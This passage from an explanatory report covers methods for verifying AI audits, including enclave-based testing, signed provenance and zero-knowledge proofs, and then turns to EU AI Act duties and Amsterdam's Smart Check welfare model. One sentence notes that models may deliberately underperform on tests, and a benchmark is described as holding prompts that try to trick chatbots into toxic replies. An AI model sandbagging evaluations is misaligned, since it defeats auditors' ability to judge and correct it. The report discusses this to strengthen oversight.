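Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Its enclaves ran on ordinary processors, not on GPUs, the chips that normally run language models. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compressed to four bits per parameter. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, XSum asks for summaries of documents, and ToxicChat contains messages to chatbots, a few of which try to trick the model into a toxic reply.

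| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers (MMLU) | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (XSum) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies (ToxicChat) | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

A token is a piece of text about four characters long. At the enclave's speed of 1.84 tokens a second, writing 500 summaries of the median length, 38 tokens, would take nearly three hours, compared with about a minute and a half on the GPU. The enclave causes little of the delay, since the same number of cores without one produced only 2.04 tokens a second. It did double the price, because it needed a larger machine. By the paper's prices, running the benchmarks in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The paper's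 headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost on the ordinary processor without an enclave.

The lower scores come mainly from the compression and a different limit on how much text the model could read at once, not from the enclave. They still matter for a gate because the protocol lets a developer audit the compressed model and serve the original, on the grounds that the log proves where the compressed one came from. The log doesn't prove that the two behave alike, and in this test their accuracy differed by 7.5 percentage points. Serving the original would bring back a form of the Llama 4 problem, even though the audit's signature would be valid. The toxicity results were almost the same, at 12 toxic replies in 500 against 13, but a developer can't assume that compression will have so little effect on every ethical requirement. Serving the version that the auditor tested would be safer.

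Newer hardware makes this easier, because GPUs can now run enclaves too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models with the protection on and off. A well-configured system lost 1–3% of its speed when answering prompts, and a badly configured one lost 30–40%. The protection slowed serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs by about 1.5%, and training on eight GPUs by 10–13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection works. Their figures exclude start-up and attestation time. But an independent survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), also reports a low overhead, under 7% for a Llama model the size of the prototype's.

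GPU enclaves have changed quickly. As recently as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described them as limited to one GPU at a time, which would have ruled out the largest models. The prototype's price is therefore a poor guide to what an enclave audit would cost today.

### A secret test of Gemini

In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced that outside organisations had tested one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, inside an enclave. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used prompts on hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks, and were from a reserve that no model had ever processed, so Google could not have trained Gemini on them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own secret prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore.

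Each side had to approve the other's code before it ran, although some of that code was secret. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how its software managed the exchange. In the full design, a company may black out parts of its code if the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The auditor then knows that the code can't leak the test questions, even without reading all of it.

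Google could not meet that standard for Gemini. Trask and colleagues report that replacing all the proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. Both compromises are understandable in a first attempt, but they meant the testers had to trust the company whose model they were testing.

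The paper reports no scores and describes no way for Gemini's users to check that the model they are using is the one that was tested. The pilot therefore did more to keep the questions and the model secret than to show the public that Google had applied a gate.

It is still a large advance on a 2024 trial involving Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which used GPT-2, a small, old model, and five rows of test data. Trask and colleagues believe theirs was the first such test to protect both a commercial model of this class and another organisation's closed benchmark. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing power, so routine use may depend more on standard contracts than on faster chips.

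Attestation is already used commercially. Schnabl and colleagues compare their design to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a service whose software outsiders can inspect. But Apple uses attestation to protect the privacy of people's requests, not to publish a model's test results.

### Signed records along the whole pipeline

An enclave audit shows how a finished model performed, but not how the developer made it. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) covers the earlier steps too. At each stage of the pipeline, a program hashes every input and output file. The work runs in an enclave, which signs a record of the hashes and the operations. The record also includes the hash of the previous stage's record, so the records form a chain. If someone secretly edited the data-cleaning record, its hash would no longer match the one stored in the training record.

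The records go into a log where people can add entries but can't alter old ones without leaving a trace. To check a model, a verification service confirms that the expected parties signed the records and that the files match their known hashes. It then confirms that the recorded operations ran as expected, and follows the chain back as far as the verifier's policy requires.

Much of this comes from the software industry, which has long worried about attackers inserting bad code into products before they reach customers. The prototype stores its entries in an extended version of the log from Sigstore, a system for signing software and checking signatures. It takes its record format from C2PA, a standard that journalists and photographers use to show an image's origin and edits. Two related tools could add further checks. SLSA sets out how to record the way software was built, and in-toto lets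 a project specify who may carry out each step and in what order. A separate project, Model Signing, signs finished model files, but a signature does not show how the developer made the model. In 2025 Spoczynski and colleagues observed that software vendors were increasingly adopting SLSA and that some developers had begun to use it for AI models.

If the hiring team had used Atlas when it retrained version 2 to fix the date bug, the chain would show a new training step and a new model hash, with no test after them. An assessor could see the gap without guessing from file names. However, a team could do part of the work on another computer and bring in the result as a new starting file. The chain would be valid from that point on but contain no record of the earlier work, so a verifier should reject unexplained starting files.

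In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. The researchers tried it on BERT, a small language model, and on programs that rank search results, the largest of which used models with about two billion parameters. They suggest future versions could add measured properties, such as fairness scores, to the chain.

### Proving the fine-tuning with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a computation was correct without revealing the data or using a special chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the data and the model without revealing them. The developer then computes a proof that anyone can check against the commitment.

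Checking the proof is much quicker than repeating the work. Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The protocol turns the claim that these products are correct into a claim about polynomials, and tests it at randomly chosen points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* in one variable can have the same value at no more than *d* points. If there are *N* possible points, a false claim therefore has at most a *d/N* chance of passing one check, and at most about an *m × d/N* chance of passing *m* rounds of checks. In practice *N* is around 2²⁵⁴, so the chance that a false claim passes is negligible.

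Computing the proof is the most computationally demanding step, so researchers have concentrated on LoRA, a less demanding form of fine-tuning (training a finished model further for a particular job). LoRA leaves each original table of numbers unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with thin tables eight numbers wide adjusts 65,536.

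*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such proofs on six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving one training step on one example took between 122 and 249 seconds, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Anyone could then check the proof in under four seconds. For the slowest model, the developer would need about 13 minutes per step, so a short run of 1,000 steps would take about nine days.

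*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, and under 0.2 seconds to check a single proof for the whole run. The paper doesn't name the model or give its size, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from a better method.

The proof also enforces limits on the training data. In one simulation, the policy capped medical examples at 5% of each pass through the data, and an auditor could confirm that the limit was met without seeing any records. Proving this is closer to checking an ethical requirement than proving that the arithmetic was right. But the proof relies on the labels in the dataset. If someone labels a patient's record "general", it counts towards the wrong limit and the proof is still valid.

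Neither system proves a test result. Researchers have proved test results for simpler models, including decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of small choices. Liao and colleagues describe a 250-second proof of a decision tree's accuracy on 5,000 images. They also describe Confidential-PROFITT, which proves within minutes that a decision tree keeps the difference in selection rates between groups (demographic parity) within set limits. A company that used a decision tree for hiring could therefore prove something very close to its fairness requirement while keeping the model secret.

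| Method | What it proves | Who must be trusted | Measured overhead | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit in an enclave | This test, run on this model, gave this score | The enclave's maker | Twice the price of the same cores without an enclave; 1–3% slower in separate GPU tests | 8 billion parameters in the prototype; Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in the pilot |
| Signed provenance | These recorded steps produced this model | The enclave's maker, and whoever runs the log and the verification service | Under 8% more training time | About 2 billion parameters |
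| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | The developer computed these updates correctly from the committed data | The authors of the proof software, and standard cryptographic assumptions | About 5 to 13 minutes per one-example step | 13 billion parameters |

For an ordinary release gate, the enclave audit is the most useful of these because it covers the test itself with tolerable overhead. Its main weakness is the hardware, since researchers have found flaws in several kinds of enclave, and a leak of a chip's secret numbers would let someone forge its signatures. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would normally have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to cheat. The *Attestable Audits* prototype lacked this separation because AWS supplied both the enclave technology and the cloud.

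The parties could repeat an audit on enclaves from several makers and decide later which result to trust. But Schnabl and colleagues warn that every extra type of enclave is another place the model or the test questions could leak from.

### What a valid proof leaves open

An enclave would sign a good selection ratio even for a hiring model that picked applicants at random, so people still have to judge the test itself. That is harder when the test data are secret. The public sees only a hash of the data and can't tell whether they include fifty hand-picked women, so the regulator who agreed the test with the auditor has to check. Someone should also read the test code. The prototype skipped any prompt that was too long for the model, which is harmless in a demonstration but could remove the hardest cases from a real audit. The attestation would still be accurate, because exactly that code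 ran. Some models may also deliberately do badly in tests, and an enclave would sign those scores too.

A developer can also withhold bad results. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one leading AI company tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) and published only the best score. Even if enclaves had signed all 27 results, the public would have seen only one. If the auditor keeps the test questions secret, the developer can't run the test alone, so the auditor can count the attempts. The auditor also needs the right to publish that count. In the design behind the Gemini pilot, the two sides agree on who receives the result, which may be only one of them.

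The public log in *Attestable Audits* is better suited to this purpose. An enclave publishes one statement when it starts and another when it finishes, so an abandoned audit should leave an opening statement with no closing one. But the opening statement doesn't identify the model, so an assessor could not tell whose audit had stopped. Adding the model's hash to the log before the test begins would let the assessor identify it.

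Finally, the protocol doesn't require anyone to act on a bad score. The enclave that serves the model shuts down if the hash is wrong, but not if the result is poor. Version 1 of the hiring model, with its ratio of 0.72, would load normally and attach the failing score to every reply. A rule that the enclave must refuse any model below 0.80 would be easy to add and would turn the audit into a real gate. The company could still run version 1 on an ordinary computer without attestation, unless its customers or the law required attestation.

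## What the EU AI Act requires a developer to document

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to assemble a file of evidence before selling the system in the EU, whereas following a standard, hiring internal auditors and testing a model in an enclave are voluntary. The provider is the company or public body that develops or commissions the system and puts it on the market, or into use, under its own name.

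A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives the examples of scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and sorting CVs, so the hiring model is high-risk. Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices. An AI system that performs a safety function in a product covered by these laws is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment.

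The high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the rules for Annex III uses were due to apply in August 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The hiring company now has until 2 December 2027 to comply.

The Act's gate is at the point where a system enters the market. According to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act doesn't cover research, testing or development before that point, except for tests in real-world conditions. A team can therefore train unfair models without breaking the Act, as long as it doesn't release them. But the file must describe how the team developed the system, so the team has to keep records from the start.

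### What goes into the file

The file starts with risk management, for which Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, take measures against them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system before release against metrics and thresholds it defined beforehand. This rule would stop the hiring company from lowering its threshold to 0.70 after seeing a score of 0.72. However, the Act doesn't set 0.80 or any other figure, so the company could have chosen 0.70 from the start.

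The technical documentation is the largest part. The European Commission's online text of *Article 11* requires the provider to write it before release, keep it up to date, and use it to demonstrate that the system complies. *Annex IV* sets the minimum contents, which include:

- the system's purpose, its version, and how that version relates to earlier ones;
- the main design choices, the assumptions about the people affected, and any trade-offs;
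- datasheets on where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them;
- the test methods and metrics, the test logs, and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible;
- the system's accuracy for particular groups, and the reasons why the chosen metrics suit it;
- changes over the system's life, and the plan for monitoring it after release.

A model card would cover only a small part of this list.

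Article 12 requires every high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can notice risks and later changes. The Act specifies what these logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified it. For the hiring model, the provider has to work out what to record. A sensible log would include the model version, the cut-off and each applicant's score.

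Article 17 requires a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures whose 13 parts include data management, incident reports, record-keeping and the responsibilities of managers and staff. The provider must also specify which tests it runs before, during and after development, and how often. A company's own gates would appear here. If the hiring company's procedure forbids any model to leave training without a fairness test, an inspector can compare that rule with the dates in the test logs.

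Providers must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but they need to keep the logs for only six months unless another law requires longer. If an applicant first suspects discrimination after a year, the provider may still have the signed test report but no record of the applicant's score.

The 2026 amendment eases the requirements for smaller companies. The Commission must create a simplified documentation form for them, and outside assessors must accept it. Smaller companies may also scale down their quality management, but the amended Article 17 still requires enough rigour to ensure that their AI systems comply.

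### Which duties can stop a release

| Duty | Gate or file | Who decides whether the provider has met it |
|---|---|---|
| Test against thresholds set in advance, and accept the remaining risk (Article 9) | Gate | The provider, which also sets the thresholds |
| Write the technical documentation (Article 11) | Gate, because it must exist before release | The provider or an outside body |
| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Gate for the function; the logs themselves are a file | The provider or an outside body |
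| Run a quality management system (Article 17) | Gate, as part of the conformity assessment | The provider or an outside body |
| Pass a conformity assessment (Article 43) | Gate | The provider or an outside body |
| Sign a declaration, apply the CE mark and register the system (Articles 47–49) | Gate, but with no new test | The provider |
| Monitor the system after release (Article 72) | File, though a bad finding can force a withdrawal | The provider, then the authorities |
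| Keep documents and logs (Articles 18 and 19) | File | The authorities, if they ask |

In the conformity assessment, someone must conclude that the system meets the requirements. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for that conclusion. This signature carries more weight than an approval in a company's own log because a false declaration can lead to a fine.

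Article 46 also lets a national authority allow a particular system onto the market before its assessment is finished, for a limited time and for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting people's lives. A provider cannot grant itself this override, and the Act has no similar procedure for a provider that wants to release a system that failed.

### Bias in the training data, from article to record

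Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also identify gaps in the data and take appropriate measures against any biases they find. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used.

A conformance matrix is a table that pairs each legal duty with the artefact that documents compliance, so an empty cell shows that a record is missing. The matrix below traces the bias duty through the hiring company's file. The company's entries are illustrative.

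| Step | Place in the Act | The hiring company's record |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Article 10(2)(f) | Examine past applications for bias against women |
| Procedure | Article 17(1)(d) and (f) | Written instructions for the data team, to follow before each training run |
| Data | Annex IV, 2(d) | Datasheet for 40,000 past applications, labelled with managers' decisions |
| Finding and remedy | Article 10(2)(g) and (h) | Two departments marked women down; the team removed their labels |
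| Test | Annex IV, 2(g) | Report on version 2: ratio 0.85, with date and signature |
| Release | Articles 43 and 47 | Conformity assessment and signed declaration |
| Inspection | Articles 21 and 74 | The authority requests the datasheet, the report and the data |

These requirements create a good paper trail by the standards of the earlier cases. The company has to explain why its metric suits the system, so it would have to defend the selection ratio in writing. The dates on the signed reports would show if a test came after the approval. Because Annex IV covers "all test reports", a company that ran twenty tests and filed one would arguably be in breach, though no court has yet ruled on the wording.

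Annex IV requires the documentation to give the model's version but not a hash, so it is weaker evidence of which model it describes. The bigger gap is that the Act sets no threshold, so a company could find that women are badly represented in its data and record a modest remedy as "appropriate". An authority could dispute that only after examining the documentation.

Testing for bias can raise a privacy problem, because a company can't compare ethnic groups without knowing people's ethnicity. The new Article 4a lets providers use such sensitive data if no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These protections are reasonable, but they make the test harder to repeat. An assessor two years later may find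 the ratio and the signature but not the data behind them. The company should therefore keep the test code, the group totals and a hash of the deleted dataset, none of which needs to identify anyone.

### Who checks the file

Article 43 prescribes "internal control" for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including education, employment, credit and law enforcement, which means the provider checks its own work. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that the development process matches the documentation. No outsider sees the file before release. The hiring company would itself write the requirement, choose the threshold, run the test and decide whether the result is good enough.

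The legislators justified this arrangement in the Act's recitals as a first step, because professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with risks such as discrimination, which was probably true at the time. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, and must consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough assessors.

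| Type of system | Who assesses it before release | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, areas 2–8, such as hiring or credit | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III, area 1: biometrics | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components in Annex I products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law names, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

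The dates match those in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The amendment treats machinery separately, in that the Commission must write AI requirements into the machinery law itself, and they are to apply by 2 August 2028.

A notified body is an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public regulator called the market surveillance authority does the assessment instead. For other products, the amendment clarifies that adding an AI safety component doesn't by itself require a manufacturer to hire a notified body. If the product law allows self-assessment, the manufacturer can do its own, provided it applies harmonised standards or official specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the system.

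Under *Annex VII*, notified bodies can examine the training and test data in full, demand more evidence, and run their own tests if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, they can get access to the trained model and its parameters. They must refuse a certificate to a system that doesn't comply, and if the training data are at fault, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. The provider also has to declare that it hasn't sent the same application to another notified body, which makes it harder to look for a lenient one. After certification, the notified body carries out periodic audits and may test the system again.

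This test is a real gate because an outside party can repeat it and block the release. Unfortunately, a hiring model that rejects thousands of people does not have to pass it, though a face-recognition system may.

The provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a released system, which is an unplanned change that affects whether the system complies or a change to its intended purpose. If the hiring company retrains its model to fix a date bug, it can't know whether compliance is affected until it reruns the fairness test. It could decide the change was minor, skip the test and never find out. A cautious provider would therefore run the test after every retraining. Providers of systems that continue to learn can describe the expected changes in the original file, and those changes don't trigger a new assessment.

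### What authorities may inspect later

A national market surveillance authority would probably be the first outsider to read the hiring model's documentation, perhaps after a complaint. Article 21 requires the provider to hand over whatever the authority needs to assess compliance, including logs under the provider's control. Article 74 gives the authority full access to the documentation and the datasets. The authority can also demand the source code, but only if that is necessary and its other checks have failed or proved insufficient.

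Under the amended Article 77, a body that enforces equality law can also get the records through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider if necessary. The body keeps any power it already has to ask the provider directly. Going through the authority could slow an investigation, although the amendment requires the authority to act without undue delay.

The Commission's AI Office supervises some systems itself, mainly those whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms. Its inspectors may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve documents. They can also order access to the system and bring in independent experts. If a company refuses, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover.

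Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading information. A company that never wrote a datasheet could therefore face a larger fine than one that fabricated it, although the second company may well have broken both rules.

These powers go well beyond what an outside researcher could expect, and the threat of an inspection may lead developers to keep better files even if no one ever inspects them. But an inspection in a biased model's third year would not help the applicants whom the model rejected in its first year.

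### The standards that should supply the details

Article 10 doesn't explain how to examine data for bias. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill such gaps. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. It then reviews each standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A provider that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that disagrees has to show why.

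So far the only harmonised standard is EN 18286, on quality management, which gained that status on 14 October 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything". The standard gives companies a framework for Article 17, and BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that other standards are meant to complement it on risk management, data governance and accuracy. EN 18286 alone also does not appear to let a biometrics company assess its own system, because that option depends on standards for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and quality management is in Article 17.

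| Subject | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Harmonised since October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026; publication forecast for 30 May 2027 |
| Transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
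| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |

iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives the forecast for logging, and Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the unfinished standards. The missing bias standard matters most for the hiring model.

Work on the standards is well behind schedule. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and originally wanted them by April 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). To speed things up, the standards bodies decided to let certain drafts skip the final vote if the earlier consultation went well. For these drafts, comments from the consultation go into the next version, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains. Companies may therefore receive a standard whose faults experts have already pointed out. That is still better than having none, as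 long as the next version follows quickly.

*capAI* (2022), by Luciano Floridi and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere, was a much earlier attempt to make the assessment concrete. It proposed a procedure for turning ethical principles into verifiable criteria. A development team follows an internal review protocol through design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement, then prepares a summary datasheet for the EU's public database. The team can also give customers a short scorecard, which is useful because the Act's technical file goes to authorities, not the public. But the detailed protocol stays inside the company, like the audit reports in Google's framework. The procedure also dates from the draft Act, so a company using it today would have to compare it with the final articles.

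### Whether the delay was justified

The amendment gives providers of Annex III systems 16 extra months and providers of AI in Annex I products 12 extra months. According to its recitals, the dates moved because the standards were late and national authorities and assessment arrangements were not ready. Keeping the old dates would have raised costs and led countries to interpret the rules differently. A small company can't easily budget for a bias examination if it doesn't know what an authority will accept, and a biometrics company may need a notified body that doesn't exist yet.

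In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or about 5 to 9% of the system's value in total. A study for the Commission estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. A company that already has such a system, as most makers of medical devices do, might pay something close to the lower estimate. A start-up with a single hiring product could spend more on the procedures than on the product. All these figures predate the final text, and the burden has been heavier than expected, according to the amendment's recitals.

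Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and argues that the amendment's changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels merely gave itself more time. This somewhat understates the effect of the provisions for smaller companies and sensitive data, which do change what providers may do. But Raposo is right about the technical documentation, because the contents of Annex IV are unchanged. A larger company will have to produce much the same documents in December 2027 as it would have in August 2026.

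People who want stronger protection have a different reason to object to the delay, which is that much of the file doesn't depend on a standard. A company can already write a datasheet, fix a threshold in advance and have someone sign the test report. Delaying this work until every standard is ready protects companies from uncertainty that affects only some of the duties. A shorter delay for basic records and a longer one for duties that need a standard or a notified body would have been easier to defend.

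Even the new dates may be tight. In 2025 the European Commission proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards, but the final law sets fixed dates. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to the Official Journal. At that speed, a logging standard published at the end of May 2027 would take effect around the start of September, leaving companies three months to adopt it.

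The delay also enlarges an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply. These systems don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so if a company lawfully sells one copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design without an Annex IV file. A version of the hiring model released in November 2027 could remain in use for years with no record that anyone tested it for bias. Retraining might end the exemption, but the amendment doesn't specify whether new training data count as a change of design. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

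## Amsterdam's Smart Check, a welfare model stopped after its pilot

Amsterdam's Smart Check model scored welfare applications and picked out those that an investigator should examine. The city began testing it for bias in 2022, two years before the AI Act entered into force. In 2023 the city piloted the model on real applicants, found that it was biased and no better than city staff, and dropped it.

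A wrong flag can be hard on the applicant. Investigators may ask for bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. More than half of the investigations of applications find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and payments may be late during an investigation. City officials also had in mind a national scandal in which the Dutch state, which used an algorithm to create risk profiles, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over it in 2021.

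### Three requirements and 15 inputs

Amsterdam started designing Smart Check in 2019. It wanted a model that would perform better than its caseworkers, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and let it investigate fewer applicants while rejecting a higher share of those investigated. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much welfare has to pay it back, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. One city document projected that the model would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

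The city also wanted staff to be able to explain each score, so it chose an explainable boosting machine. This type of model learns a separate curve for each input, and sometimes for pairs of inputs, and adds up the results, so a caseworker can see how much an input such as the applicant's assets added to the score. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. A score above 0.56 sent the application for further investigation.

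The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", although in ordinary work they flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, warned that a model trained on old cases would reproduce their biases.

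### The council of welfare recipients objects

In autumn 2021 city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent them. These members could speak from experience, unlike the students at the telemedicine start-up TM, who had only imagined being patients. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council distrusted the plan from the start.

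Two more meetings followed, and the members' comments led the city to use fewer inputs and drop some that could introduce bias, such as age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council then withdrew from the project.

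The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, and the city went ahead. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because its members were too afraid of another scandal. He may be right, but that doesn't address their objection. A bias test can measure whether a model treats groups equally, but it can't determine whether the city should score every applicant to find a few who cheat.

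### The first bias test

The city ran the first model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged applications to see which flags were right, with no consequences for the applicants.

The city measured fairness by the *false positive share*, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. Officials chose it because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports gives the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality, scaled here to 1,000 people in each group.

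| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Did not merit investigation | 530 | 403 |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged (17.7 / 13.7 = 1.29). The false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong, was higher for Dutch applicants. The city rejected that measure because it considered it too focused on the model's efficiency.

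The false positive rate probably matters more to a blameless applicant, and by that measure the gap was much wider, at 44% for non-Dutch applicants against 26% for Dutch ones. The city's measure understates this gap because its investigators judged a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants in the data to be blameless. If the city had brought the non-Dutch share down to 13.7% as well, the model could have passed the gate even though a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

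The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also ran the test on its own caseworkers, which few developers do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

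### Changing the weights

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias. They used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts when the model learns. Among people who had merited investigation, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. They did the reverse for people who had not merited investigation. This weakened the association in the training data between the circumstances of non-Western applicants and errors.

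The method worked on the groups it targeted. The false positive share was now almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look. "Because it was fair … we could continue the process," de Koning said.

The team did not try to correct other biases, and the gap between men and women remained. Full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting increased that difference. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew.

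Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which is a little too strong, because a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. But if two groups have different shares of blameless people, no model that wrongly flags anyone can equalise the share of people flagged, the false discovery rate and the false positive rate. If the first two are equal, the same share of each group is wrongly flagged. The group with the smaller share of blameless people then has a higher false positive rate, because that rate is the proportion of blameless people who are flagged.

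### The register entry and a last warning

In spring 2023 the city added Smart Check to the Algorithm Register, a public register of government algorithms. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model's data sources and impact assessments and describes the human checks. One enforcement employee would decide whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another would investigate it, and someone in a different department would make the final decision. According to the entry, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and judged applications better than staff did.

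Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had seen the plan that February and thought it could not be fixed. In a letter to officials, he warned that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall but still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off. Such biases would be hard to detect because each further division makes the groups smaller.

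Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

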